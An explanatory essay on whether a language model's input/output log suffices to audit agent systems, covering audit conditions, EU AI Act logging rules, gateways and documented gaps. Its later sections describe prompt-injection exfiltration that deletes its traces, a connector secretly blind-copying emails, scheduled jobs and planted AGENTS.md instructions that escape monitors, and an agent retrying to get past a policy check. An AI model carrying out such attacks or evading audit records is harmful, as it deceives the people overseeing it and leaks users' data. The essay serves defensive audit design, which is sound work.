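# Is logging a language model's every input and output enough to audit the system around it?

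## What does a log of the model record, and what does an audit need?

A log is a record that a computer system writes of its own operation as it runs, with one entry per event. Engineers read logs to find faults, and auditors read them, sometimes months later, to establish what the system did and whether it followed the rules.

A language model takes in text and produces text in reply, so a company can easily log it by storing every input and output. But many AI systems connect the model to search engines, databases, mail programs, code runners and other models, and these systems can send messages, change records and make payments. Whether the model's log is enough to audit such a system depends on how much of the system's activity passes through the model and on what the auditor has to establish.

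A module is any part of the system that receives and sends messages, such as the language model itself, a tool, a database, or another model. The model log records every input to and output from one language model.

### How a model uses other modules

A language model can send an email only through other software. It writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software assembles the model's input, carries out the tool calls and returns the results. Engineers often call this software a harness or scaffold, but "orchestrating program" describes it better.

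Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the tool-use cycle. The program sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a schema that defines the form of its arguments. The model replies with one or more tool calls. The program reads the arguments, runs the operation, and sends a new request that contains the original messages, the model's reply and the result. This repeats until the model's reply contains no tool calls. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps, and each result carries an identifier that links it to its call.

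The model log therefore holds the tool descriptions, the calls and the results, but not the work done between a call and its result, because that work doesn't pass through the model. According to Anthropic, Claude receives only the schema the developer supplied and the result the developer's code returned.

A result recorded in a log doesn't prove that the action took place. OpenAI's *Function calling* includes a sample email function that prints the address and text on the screen, sends nothing, and returns the status "sent". The function is only for teaching, and a comment in the code explains that it doesn't send email. But the model's logs could be identical whether it was connected to this function or to a working mail server.

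The tool call itself can also contain little information. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. For example, if the user has picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should take no arguments and the code should supply the order number. The same guide recommends merging two functions that always run in sequence. Both practices are sensible because they give the model fewer chances to err, but the logged refund call then contains no order number, and a merged call records two operations as one.

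### An office assistant with seven hops

In an invented example, an employee asks an office assistant to find the signed contract with a supplier and mail it to the supplier's accountant. The assistant's language model writes a call to a search module, which queries an index of the company's documents and passes the candidates to a separate re-ranking model, which sorts them by relevance. The language model reads the sorted results, picks the contract and writes a call to a mail module. The mail module fetches the file from a file store, passes the finished message through a filter that looks for confidential data, and sends it to a mail server.

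One call from one module to another, with its reply, is a hop.

| From | To | What passes | In the model log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Search module | A query; five documents come back | Yes |
| Search module | Index | The query; fifty candidates come back | No |
| Search module | Re-ranking model | Fifty candidates; a sorted list comes back | No |
| Language model | Mail module | Address, text and file name; "sent" comes back | Yes |
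| Mail module | File store | The file name; the file comes back | No |
| Mail module | Filter | The finished message; "pass" or "block" comes back | No |
| Mail module | Mail server | The message; an acceptance comes back | No |

That makes seven hops, and the model log records two of them. The count excludes the exchange with the employee and treats the orchestrating program as a relay between the model and its tools. The company could also store the re-ranking model's inputs and outputs, but they would form a second model log.

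The sent email is a side effect, a lasting change that a module makes outside its reply. The model log contains the request to send it and the word "sent". It includes the attachment's name but not the file.

A message graph is a drawing of the system with a point for each module and a line between each pair of modules that exchange messages. The office assistant's graph has eight points and seven lines. Larger systems may add a subagent, a second language model with its own tools that the first model delegates a task to. A trace is the joined record of all the hops that one request caused. A span is the entry for a single operation, with its start, its end and the operation that caused it.

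To record the five missing hops, the company could add logging to each module. It could also route the calls through a gateway, a checkpoint that records or refuses them. A third option is kernel-level capture, in which the operating system records the programs started, files opened and connections made. All of these add to the cost of running the system and keeping its records.

### Watching, seeing inside, answering later

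Monitoring means watching a system as it runs so that somebody can step in. A system is observable if engineers can see what goes on inside it, usually to find a fault. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to establish later what it did, in what context, whether it broke a rule, and who or what was responsible. An alarm that rings when the office assistant sends fifty emails in a minute is an example of monitoring, and a chart of how long the re-ranking model takes is an example of observability. Neither would help an auditor find out whether a manager had approved a particular email sent last March.

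*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds its argument on a similar case. A company's agent (a language model that acts through tools) reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Somebody must now establish what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who was responsible. In the paper, accountability is the ability to determine compliance and responsibility, and auditing is reconstructing events from the evidence. The paper holds that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable.

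They also answer the objection that observability is enough. A dashboard can record prompts and tool names and still omit approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against alteration. That records can lack these things is true without a survey, but their view of current practice relies on a published survey of 17 observability tools and what it specifies. That view is therefore more a reading of the literature than a test of products.

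### Five conditions

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor must deliver, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The action under audit is s, c is its context, ν is the finding (whether the system complied with or violated the policy), r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record. Each of the five elements needs its own kind of evidence.

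**Action recoverability** is the extent to which an auditor can reconstruct an agent's actions from the log. If a log shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the returned data, the auditor knows the call happened but can't reconstruct it. The paper therefore uses two measures: the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the log, and the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. A log can score 100% on the first and close to zero on the second.

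For the office assistant, the share of actions recorded depends on which actions the company counts. A model log with entries for two of the seven hops covers 29% if all seven are policy-relevant, but 100% if only the model's own tool calls are. The paper leaves this choice to each deployment, so any coverage figure is hard to interpret without the list of actions counted.

**Lifecycle coverage** concerns the context, c. In the paper's scenario, a policy check blocks the agent's first email, the agent retries with altered text, and a person approves the second attempt. A record of only the customer query and the final email would be accurate, but an auditor could not tell from it whether the agent had evaded a rule. Lifecycle coverage is measured by the share of phases recorded, including retries, approvals and handovers, and by the amount of activity in the missing phases. Both are needed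 because a record that covers 90% of phases may lack one step or a thousand.

**Policy checkability** means that somebody can decide mechanically, from the record, whether the system complied with a policy. The paper's framework allows three results: comply, violate, and undecidable (written ⊥). It covers only structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer is closer to the email recipient's complaint, but it falls outside the framework.

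**Responsibility attribution** requires tracing an action from the module that carried it out back to whoever started it. When one agent delegates to another, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service, a log may hold only the final call. For the office assistant's email, the chain runs from the mail server through the mail module and the language model to the employee. The model log contains the middle of this chain, and it identifies the employee only if the orchestrating program writes a name into the model's input. Even a complete chain shows only who called whom, so finding which link was at fault takes more work.

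**Evidence integrity** underlies the other four. If an administrator can change an entry undetected, even a full log is weak evidence, so some systems keep tamper-evident records.

The paper argues that each condition can fail while the others hold, and that candidates for a sixth either reduce to one of the five (timeliness, for instance, belongs under policy checkability) or limit how one may collect evidence, as privacy does. It acknowledges that it has no formal proof that the five are complete. It also reports no full audit of a deployed system against all five conditions and gives no guidance on what scores are good enough. The framework is best taken as a checklist with definitions. Its definition of auditability is useful because it makes a run of a system auditable only relative to a set of policies, a record and a set of thresholds, so the same model log can satisfy one set of policies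 and fail another.

### What one missing field does

Suppose the company requires a person's approval before the assistant mails a contract to an outsider. The orchestrating program shows the employee an "Approve" button, waits for the click, and passes the call to the mail module. The click isn't recorded anywhere, and it never enters the model's input.

An auditor opens the model log and finds the call, the address, the file name and the word "sent". If a fault had made the program skip the button, the log would contain the same entries. Even with every prompt, search result and email from the past year, the auditor could not tell whether the email had been approved.

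Proposition 1 of Nian and colleagues states this in general form. Let π be a structural policy, F the set of fields needed to decide it, and S the set of steps whose records could help, including approval steps. If some field in F is missing from the record of every step in S, then π is undecidable from those records. This follows because deciding π requires each field in F to be recorded in at least one step in S, and the missing field is recorded in none.

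The authors say this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable". It matters in practice because whoever designs the log format settles, before anything has gone wrong, which questions an auditor will be able to answer. An auditor can sometimes infer a missing field. For example, if the mail module's code refuses every call that lacks an approval, then the word "sent" implies that somebody approved. But that inference depends on knowing which version of the code ran that day and that it worked, and the model log contains neither fact.

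Even with an approval field, a missing entry could mean either that nobody approved or that the program failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the beginning and end of each phase, and treat the problem as open.

### The logging duty in European law

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act sets a logging duty for high-risk AI systems, although it does not apply yet. High-risk systems include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The duty would probably cover an assistant that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that only finds and mails contracts.

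The European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and they must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the organisation that uses the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not mention tool calls, approvals or messages between modules.

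The duty applies to the whole system, not only to its model. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission cites recital 97, under which models are essential components of AI systems but are not AI systems on their own. The Commission also confirms there that the rules for AI systems apply to agents. Under draft guidelines of May 2026, as summarized in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission would classify linked systems as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual.

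How much a provider must record is debatable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures arise in delegation and human oversight. The article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which a provider could interpret more narrowly than the paper does.

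The duty was to take effect for the first high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the duty only if their design later changes significantly. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

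## When is the model log enough?

A company that would like to keep the model log and nothing else has a reasonable argument for doing so.

### The case for the model log

When one model directs all the tools, a tool runs only after the model writes a call, and its result affects later choices only after the model reads it. The log therefore shows each choice along with the information the model had at the time. It also records these events in a single sequence, so an auditor doesn't have to reconcile timestamps from different modules.

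*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates an attack on a GPT-4 assistant connected to Gmail and Google Drive. A malicious email instructed the model to send out a sensitive document from the drive, then delete both the email it had received and the one it had sent. The attack succeeded and removed its traces from the mailbox. A model log would still contain the instructions, the call that fetched the document and the calls that deleted the emails, because all of them passed through the model.

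A broader version of the argument is that people can inspect a system by reading the text that passes between its components. LessWrong's *Language model cognitive architecture*, a wiki entry that Seth Herd last edited in September 2024, describes systems in which a language model does much of the reasoning and other components fill in what it lacks, such as memory. Herd and other writers on AI safety have made this argument about such systems since 2023. A neural network's internal calculations are very hard to interpret, but the plans, memories and tool results that pass between the components are mostly in English that people can read. Developers can also stop the program and edit them.

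Proponents of "safety-first" architectures proposed building on this by splitting planning, memory and evaluation among separate components that exchange standard, readable messages, so that reviewers could check a plan before another component carried it out. One of them compared the arrangement to a company where every employee works through a shared project tool that the chief executive can read and edit.

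They also conceded that a model's text may not reflect the computation that produced it, and that training could push models towards hidden codes in what they write. They acknowledged that transcripts would soon grow too long for people to read, so reviewers would need software to pick out the dangerous parts, and that a person who approves each proposed action still sees nothing of what happens inside a single run of the model. They presented the argument as speculative, and they aimed to keep AI systems correctable while they run, rather than to audit them afterwards.

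The argument applies to every connection between modules, but the model log records only those with the language model on one side, which leaves a further gap for an auditor. The gap was small in the first agents of 2023, such as AutoGPT, which had a language model prompt itself in a loop, because nearly everything returned to the model. It is large in the office assistant, where most messages pass between other modules.

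### What has to be true of the system

The message graph shows which connections between modules the log covers. The graph consists of a set M of modules and a set E of pairs of modules that exchange messages. If m is the language model, the model log covers a pair only when m belongs to it. In the office assistant, E has seven pairs and m belongs to two. Suppose a developer rearranged the same eight modules into a star graph, with the language model calling each of the other seven directly. E would still have seven pairs, but the log would cover all of them.

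A star is not sufficient, because a line on the graph shows only that two modules exchange messages. For the model log to establish everything the system did, five things have to hold:

1. Every message has the model at one end.
2. The orchestrating program alters nothing. It delivers each call exactly as the model wrote it, and each result exactly as the module returned it, and makes no calls of its own.
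3. Each module's reply states its side effects, or an auditor can recompute them from the call, the module's version and its stored state.
4. No other channel exists. Nothing else carries information between modules or changes what they have stored.
5. The log is whole, with every input and output complete and in order.

The first condition guarantees that every message enters or leaves the model. The fifth guarantees that the log contains each message, and the second guarantees that the module at the other end sent or received the same text. The auditor therefore has every message.

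To get from messages to actions, treat a module as a function f. It takes a call c and a stored state s, and produces a reply r, a new state s′ and side effects e:

(r, s′, e) = f(c, s)

The log supplies c and r. If r does not specify e, the auditor also needs the module's version, which fixes f, and its state s. The auditor can start from a saved copy of the state and rerun the logged calls in order, using the state each call produces as the starting state for the next. This works only if nothing else changed the state between calls (the fourth condition) and f always gives the same output for the same call and state. If a module reads the clock, draws random numbers or looks something up on the internet, the replay fails unless someone saved the values it read.

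When a condition fails, two different runs can leave identical logs. The second condition fails, for example, if the orchestrating program sends a payment call, gets no response for thirty seconds and sends it again. The model wrote one call and read one result, so the log shows one payment, although the payment module received two requests.

The fourth condition can fail even in a perfect star. A code runner might write a file to a shared folder, and a mail module might later attach whatever the folder contains. The model log would include both calls but not what passed between the two modules. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers about such arrangements in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of "least common mechanism" treats anything several users share as a possible path for information between them.

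An auditor can sometimes reconstruct what happened even when a condition fails. If the orchestrating program fills in an order number that the user picked from a menu, it has altered the model's call, but an auditor can recover the number from the program's code and a record of the menu choice. The auditor then needs both of these as well as the model log.

Meeting the first condition in full would sometimes be a mistake. The employee's click on "Approve" is also a message, so it would have to pass through the model on its way to the mail module. But an approval is meant to require something the model can't supply by itself, so a sensible designer would keep the click away from the model and record it separately.

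### A calculator, a search and an email

A calculator is the easiest case. The model writes a call containing 1,240 × 12, and the calculator returns 14,880. The calculator stores nothing and its only effect is its reply, so the log contains everything it did. If a bug made it return a wrong answer, the log would show the wrong answer the model used.

This assumes that the module is only a calculator, and the log's only evidence of that is the tool's description. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how to decide what an agent may do, describes two ways such descriptions can mislead. Some omit side effects from the start, and others become wrong when developers change the code without updating the description. The review recommends checking what each tool can actually do and tying the result to the tool's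 version and to a hash of its schema, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the schema's text does.

A search over a changing index is harder to audit. Suppose the assistant mailed the original supplier contract on 3 March, and an auditor finds in June that a later amendment had replaced it. The model log shows the query and the five documents it returned, none of which is the amendment. Either the amendment wasn't in the index yet, or the search module ranked it too low. Rerunning the query in June doesn't show which happened, because the index has changed since. If the company kept dated versions of the index, the auditor could run the query against the 3 March version. The model log alone is enough to establish what the model had read before it chose the contract.

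The office assistant's search module also calls a re-ranking model, which breaks the first condition. An auditor can still meet that condition by treating the search module, the index and the re-ranking model as a single module with one line to the language model. This works on any system, since combining everything except the language model into one module always leaves a star with one line. But the third condition then becomes much harder to meet, because the auditor needs the version and stored state of everything in the combined module, and the re-ranking model has to return the same order whenever it receives the same candidates.

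The model log isn't enough to audit the mail module, because the reply "sent" doesn't prove that the module sent anything. To work out what it did, an auditor would also need the module's code and settings (it might copy every message to an archive, for instance), the file as it stood that day, and the version of the confidentiality filter. Even then, rerunning the module wouldn't show whether the mail server accepted the message, because that depended on the server's condition that afternoon.

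The company could fix this by having the module's reply include the full list of recipients, a hash of the attachment and the mail server's receipt number. The model log would then contain most of what happened. The auditor would still have to trust the module, but could now compare its reply with the mail server's records.

### Forcing every message through one point

A company could design a system to meet the conditions. The usual method, which comes from computer security research of the 1970s, is to make every message pass through a single checkpoint.

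The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it feared that a malicious user would write a program to read other people's files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they can't know that it meets the first two requirements.

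Anderson applied the requirements to a computer of the day, the HIS 635. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, and most of that ran with the memory check suspended. GCOS III didn't qualify as the checkpoint either, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. An orchestrating program creates a similar difficulty when it acts on a model's behalf in ways that the model log doesn't record.

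Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement to check every access "complete mediation". It covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and it depends on a reliable way to identify the source of each request. They were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Saved search results cause a similar problem in an audit, because the model log can show a search when the system reused an earlier result and did not query the index.

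Both works were concerned with preventing access, but a point that every request must pass through is also a good place to record every request. Saltzer and Schroeder considered recording breaches instead of preventing them, but noted that designers rarely relied on this because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the record of it.

It is easy to miss a route that tool calls can take. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) describes an agent product, FIA Workbench, that can follow a fixed procedure to prepare a quarterly report. Tool calls inside the procedure never reach the product's approval check, because the program runs that check only in the authorization step of a different working mode. The product still scans content and writes audit entries. In a separate version built for experiments, every call inside the procedure went through an access check, so testing only that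 version would not have exposed the gap.

### A hub in the middle

Wu and colleagues built IsolateGPT to stop one third-party app from interfering with another. The system has a central hub and multiple spokes. Each spoke runs as a separate process, with one app and its own language model and memory. Spokes can't contact each other directly.

Suppose the user asks for an email with an attachment from a cloud drive. The hub's planner, a language model, chooses the email app, and the hub starts a spoke for it. The language model in that spoke determines that it needs a file from elsewhere. The spoke requests that function from the hub, which returns the formats for the request and the expected answer. The spoke sends its request, the hub relays it to the drive's spoke, and the file returns the same way. The user has to consent along the way, although a saved permission can replace repeated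 questions. Ordinary software handles every exchange between hub and spokes, because text that misleads a language model does not mislead a fixed program.

The message graph is now close to a star, but with the hub at its centre. At least three language models take part in the example, and no single model's log covers the whole exchange. The hub could record every message between apps, but it does not relay traffic between an app and that app's own online service. Its record would therefore show that the email spoke obtained a file and finished its task, but not what the mail service did. Wu and colleagues similarly exclude attacks that stay inside a single app from their scope.

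IsolateGPT was as capable as an ordinary assistant without isolation on tasks that required several apps to work together. Both scored 0.95 for overall correctness. Isolation added less than 30% to the running time for about three-quarters of the queries. Of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against the ordinary assistant. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, each of which carried a warning, and the outcome depended on whether the user refused. These results are good evidence that a hub is practical, but weaker evidence about auditing, which Wu and colleagues did not test.

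### What a gateway records

A gateway is a smaller change, since developers can place one in front of existing tools without giving each app its own model. Nian and colleagues use the example of Aegis, which sits between the model's tool call and its execution and adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. For each call, Aegis records the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and decision. It also stores "allowed", "blocked", "pending" and "approved" as separate states, which would preserve the approval missing from the office assistant's model log.

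But a gateway in that position records the same two hops as the office assistant's model log. To record the other five, the company would also have to route the search and mail modules' calls through the gateway and block every direct route. Even then, the gateway would not record what the mail server did after accepting the message, and extending it further would always leave some last module whose internal work it did not record.

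Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put a checkpoint that grants or refuses permission. Their comparison also applies to logging, because a checkpoint can't record information that doesn't reach it.

| Checkpoint | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool names and arguments | Calls that take another route |
| In the orchestrating program | Steps, tasks and subagents | Activity outside that program's framework |
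| Around each tool | The tool and its arguments | Hidden side effects |
| At a gateway or tool server | The operation, its target and the credentials | The task behind the call |
| In the operating system | Files, connections and programs | The purpose of an email or a transfer |
| At the final service | The operation it carries out | Everyone in the chain except the credential holder |

A checkpoint near the model has more information about the task, but one near the resource is harder to bypass, so the review recommends layering several. Its entries are judgements from the literature, and it doesn't include measurements of how much each checkpoint missed.

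Sending everything through one gateway can also make parallel calls queue. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The gateway uses a language model to classify each call, which takes about 358 milliseconds, so it can handle about 2.8 calls a second. An earlier version of the paper claimed 15 a second because it based the figure on the time needed to produce a single token. If an agent starts ten one-second searches at once without the gateway, they all finish after one second. If the gateway checks them one at a time, the last search starts after about 3.6 seconds and finishes after about 4.6.

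Most of that delay comes from judging the calls. The gateway's other steps, including its audit entry, take 11.3 microseconds in total, so ten calls would delay each other by about a tenth of a millisecond. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) names lost throughput as a key concern for checkpoints of this kind and reports a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds over 10,000 simulated traces. That is the delay for a single request, so it doesn't establish how the checkpoint performs when hundreds arrive together.

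Running several copies of the gateway would shorten the queue, but some rules depend on the order of events. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, where each step is harmless alone. A copy that handles only the email can't apply a rule against that sequence unless it has the history from the other copies. The company would also have to combine the copies' records afterwards.

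A single gateway is also a single point of failure. If it stops, the company can halt all tool calls or let them through unrecorded. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "fail-safe defaults" favours halting, because people quickly notice when a system refuses legitimate requests, but may not notice for a long time when it allows requests it should refuse. Halting also ensures that no calls go missing from the audit record, but it means a fault in the gateway stops every employee's assistant at once.

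Anderson's third requirement is a reason to keep the gateway simple. The gateway in *Governed MCP* contains a language model with seven billion parameters, which nobody can test completely. A company that wants such a model to screen its tool calls could put it in a separate module and record the calls with a program short enough to check line by line.

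## What does the model log miss?

Few working systems meet all five conditions. Security companies and researchers have documented what is missing from the model log when a system doesn't meet one of them. In several of these cases, a careful reader of the log could still have worked out much of what happened.

### A connector that copied every email

In September 2025 the security company Koi discovered that postmark-mcp, a connector that lets AI assistants send email, was secretly sending a copy of each message to its developer. The connector used the Model Context Protocol, and its developer distributed it through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the first fifteen versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the blind-copy field.

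The package took its name from Postmark, an email delivery company. Postmark confirmed in a security alert that it had nothing to do with the package and that version 1.0.16 secretly copied emails to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the same version and method.

A model log would look the same before and after the change. The connector adds the blind copy after it receives the call and returns only a success message, so the third condition fails because the reply doesn't include the side effects.

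An auditor who knows when version 1.0.16 was installed can infer which emails were leaked, since every email call made during that time must have produced a hidden copy. The model log then becomes very useful, because it contains the text of those emails and shows which passwords the company has to change. But the version number comes from the company's installation records, and until somebody had read the connector's code, a reader of the model log had no reason to suspect anything. Koi and Postmark both told users to check their email logs, which record what the connector sent rather than what the model asked for.

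The number of victims is uncertain. Koi, which sells protection against packages of this kind, estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the developer. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth of them were in use, each at a different organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the package was uploaded on 15 September, eleven days before OSV published its entry, and had only 1,643 downloads in total.

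Most tools that do more than they report are probably not malicious. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. They write Φ for what a tool is for and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, and they count a tool as inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

A tool may do a different job from the one described, or have an effect that the description leaves out. One of their examples is a weather tool that also stores the city the user asked about, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had good reasons for this, but neither the model nor the user is told about it.

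The study found that 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the total, did not match their descriptions, and 35% of the 2,214 connectors had at least one such tool. Most of these tools did a different job from the one described, and many did less than described. About 470 had undeclared side effects, which is 24.8% of the mismatched tools and 2.5% of all those collected. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

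A language model made these judgements, and people checked a sample. They upheld 192 of 200 reported mismatches, but also found five mismatches among 200 tools that the model had passed, which suggests that it missed several hundred in the full set. The figures are only a rough guide to what model logs miss, because a tool can report an effect in its result even if its description omits it, and because the study covered only connectors written in Python.

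### One command, many programs

Coding agents usually have a tool that runs commands on a computer. A command to build software can start dozens of programs, which read, write and download files. The model receives only what these programs print, so its log contains only the command and its printed output.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentSight* that a single such command can escape any monitor that runs inside the agent's own software. Their tool, AgentSight, combines the text sent to and from the model with the operating system's record of what the agent's programs do.

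In one test of AgentSight, a coding agent was told to download and build a project. The project's introductory file sent the agent to a web page that contained a hidden instruction. The agent followed it, read the computer's list of user accounts and sent the list to an outside server, using a command disguised as a necessary build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the page visit to the data transfer, and merged them into 37.

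The model log would have contained both the hidden instruction and the command the model issued in response, so a careful reader could have recognised the attack. To confirm that the list had left the computer, the reader would also have needed a record of the file the command opened and the connection it made. The printed output might have shown this, but programs often print nothing when they succeed.

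The model log would have been much weaker evidence if the harmful step had been in the project's own build script. The model could have run that script without reading it, and the log would then have shown an ordinary build command followed by ordinary progress messages. An auditor can fairly safely infer what a command did when it does one well-known thing, such as listing the files in a folder. That inference is unsafe for installers, build scripts and test suites, unless the company has kept the exact files that the command ran.

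Zheng and colleagues describe two more cases, neither of which is an attack. In the first, a research agent called a search tool with the wrong arguments, received an error and kept repeating the same call. A model log would show this in full, because every error message went back to the model. In the second, six coding agents worked on one project in parallel, and some got stuck retrying because another agent had locked a file they needed. Each agent's model log could show the failed attempts, but an auditor would need the operating system's record of all six to find out which agent held the file.

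That record isn't enough by itself either. As Zheng and colleagues point out, an agent that writes a script to analyse data looks the same at the operating-system level as a hijacked agent that writes a malicious one. The two differ in the instructions that came before, which are in the model log.

### Effects after the agent has stopped

An agent can also schedule actions for later. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which somebody asks a coding agent to install a scheduled job. The agent writes a script and adds an entry to the computer's schedule, then exits. An hour later the computer's scheduler, a separate program that the agent didn't start, runs the script. The script opens a network connection that would give the attacker remote control of the machine.

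Bao and colleagues compare how much of this different kinds of record contain.

| Record | Request to the agent | Later run and connection | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application logs (LangSmith, Langfuse) | Yes, with the installation of the job | No | No |
| System logs (Falco, Tracee) | No, only the files written | Yes | At best to the agent's whole session |
| AgentSight | Yes | No | No |
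| AgentLoupe | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In this case, a model log falls into the same category as application logs. AgentSight follows only programs that descend from the agent, and the scheduler isn't one of them. It also relies partly on timing, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, but this job ran an hour later. AgentLoupe attaches a label to each file the agent writes and passes the label on to any program that opens the file. In the test, it collected 165 log entries from five exchanges with the model and traced the network connection back to the exchange that produced the script.

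The AgentLoupe row is based on a test, but the rows for the other tools appear to be based on their designs, since Bao and colleagues list a comparison in the same environment as future work. Their reasoning about the scheduler is still convincing. But they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's labels create false links or miss real ones, and two case studies aren't enough to tell.

The model log includes the call that installed the job, with its hourly schedule, and probably the script as well. An auditor can use these to predict that the job ran every hour, assuming the computer stayed on, nobody edited or removed the job, and the script worked. The auditor has to confirm each of those assumptions elsewhere.

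The auditor also has to find the right log entry. An investigation usually starts from the harm, such as a strange network connection one day. If the connection came from a job that the agent installed three weeks earlier, the model log for that day may be empty.

Delayed effects are often legitimate. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to mail a list of unpaid invoices to the accountant every Monday. The model makes one call to the mail module's scheduling function. After a year the module has sent 52 emails, each with a different list attached, but the model log contains only that call and the word "scheduled". If one of those lists included another client's invoices, the log couldn't show which week that happened.

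### A file left for the next session

In their second test, Bao and colleagues used a file to carry an instruction from one session to another. Many coding agents start by reading AGENTS.md, a file where developers describe how they want the agent to work. In the first session, an instruction was added to this file telling the agent to run a command when asked an ordinary question. In a later session, a user asked such a question, and the agent ran the command without mentioning it. The command was harmless and only printed a word.

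AgentLoupe made 126 log entries across the two sessions and linked the sessions through the file. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight could have observed what happened in each session but could not have linked them.

The model logs contain most of the evidence in this case, but it is split between two sessions. The first session's log shows the call that changed the file. The second session's log shows the instruction among the model's inputs, followed by the call that carried it out. An auditor with only the second log would know what the agent had read and could explain the command, but would not know who had put the instruction in the file.

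With both logs, the auditor can search them for matching wording. This works when the wording is distinctive, nobody edited the file in between, and no other person or program could have written the same text. The company must also have kept the first log, which may belong to another employee or date from months earlier. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends that a company keep the history behind each stored memory for as long as the memory exists.

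An attacker can plant the instruction without access to the company's computers. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the page's instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites.

A search for matching text can also fail because some systems rewrite their memories, merging notes from many sessions into shorter ones. Shah and Kathrotia report that in 48 of 49 combinations of a memory system and a model, the rewriting kept a claim but dropped the limits its source placed on its use. For example, the note "the supplier's email claims that contracts need no approval" might become "the supplier's contracts need no approval". The later model log would contain the second sentence, with no sign that it began as the supplier's claim. To trace it, an auditor would need a record of which notes went into the merged one.

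### Changes to what the model reads

The first four gaps concern events outside the model. The orchestrating program can also change what the model receives, which violates the second condition.

When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the program replaces the older messages with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had stated. For example, a summary might drop a user's earlier instruction to the office assistant not to mail anything outside the company. Extracting the constraints first and storing them separately preserved most of them. In another study, agents solved as many coding tasks at a lower cost when programs replaced old tool results with short placeholders instead of summaries. Shah and Kathrotia conclude that rewriting the text probably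 does more damage than shortening it.

A complete model log is good evidence of compaction, because an auditor can compare a request that contains the user's constraint with a later one that doesn't and find where the constraint disappeared. If a second language model wrote the summary, that model's log contains the text it was given. This works only if the log stores every request in full. A company might save space by storing only the new messages each time, and its log would then make it look as though the model could still read a constraint that the program had already removed.

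Restoring an earlier state is harder to audit. When an agent goes wrong, the orchestrating program can remove the latest messages from the conversation and let the agent try again. Removing the messages doesn't recall an email or undo a change to a file, so the model may start again with false information about what has happened. Approvals can also remain in effect after a restart. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which retries and restarts led an agent to carry out an action several times when the user had approved it once. The remedy was to count how many times each approval had been used and store the count outside the model's input.

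When the orchestrating program removes messages from a request, they can still influence the model if the server keeps the results calculated from them. As a language model reads text, the server stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. A study of seven families of open models, which Shah and Kathrotia summarise, found that leftover results changed the outcome of a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the text of the removed messages was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache solved the problem every time.

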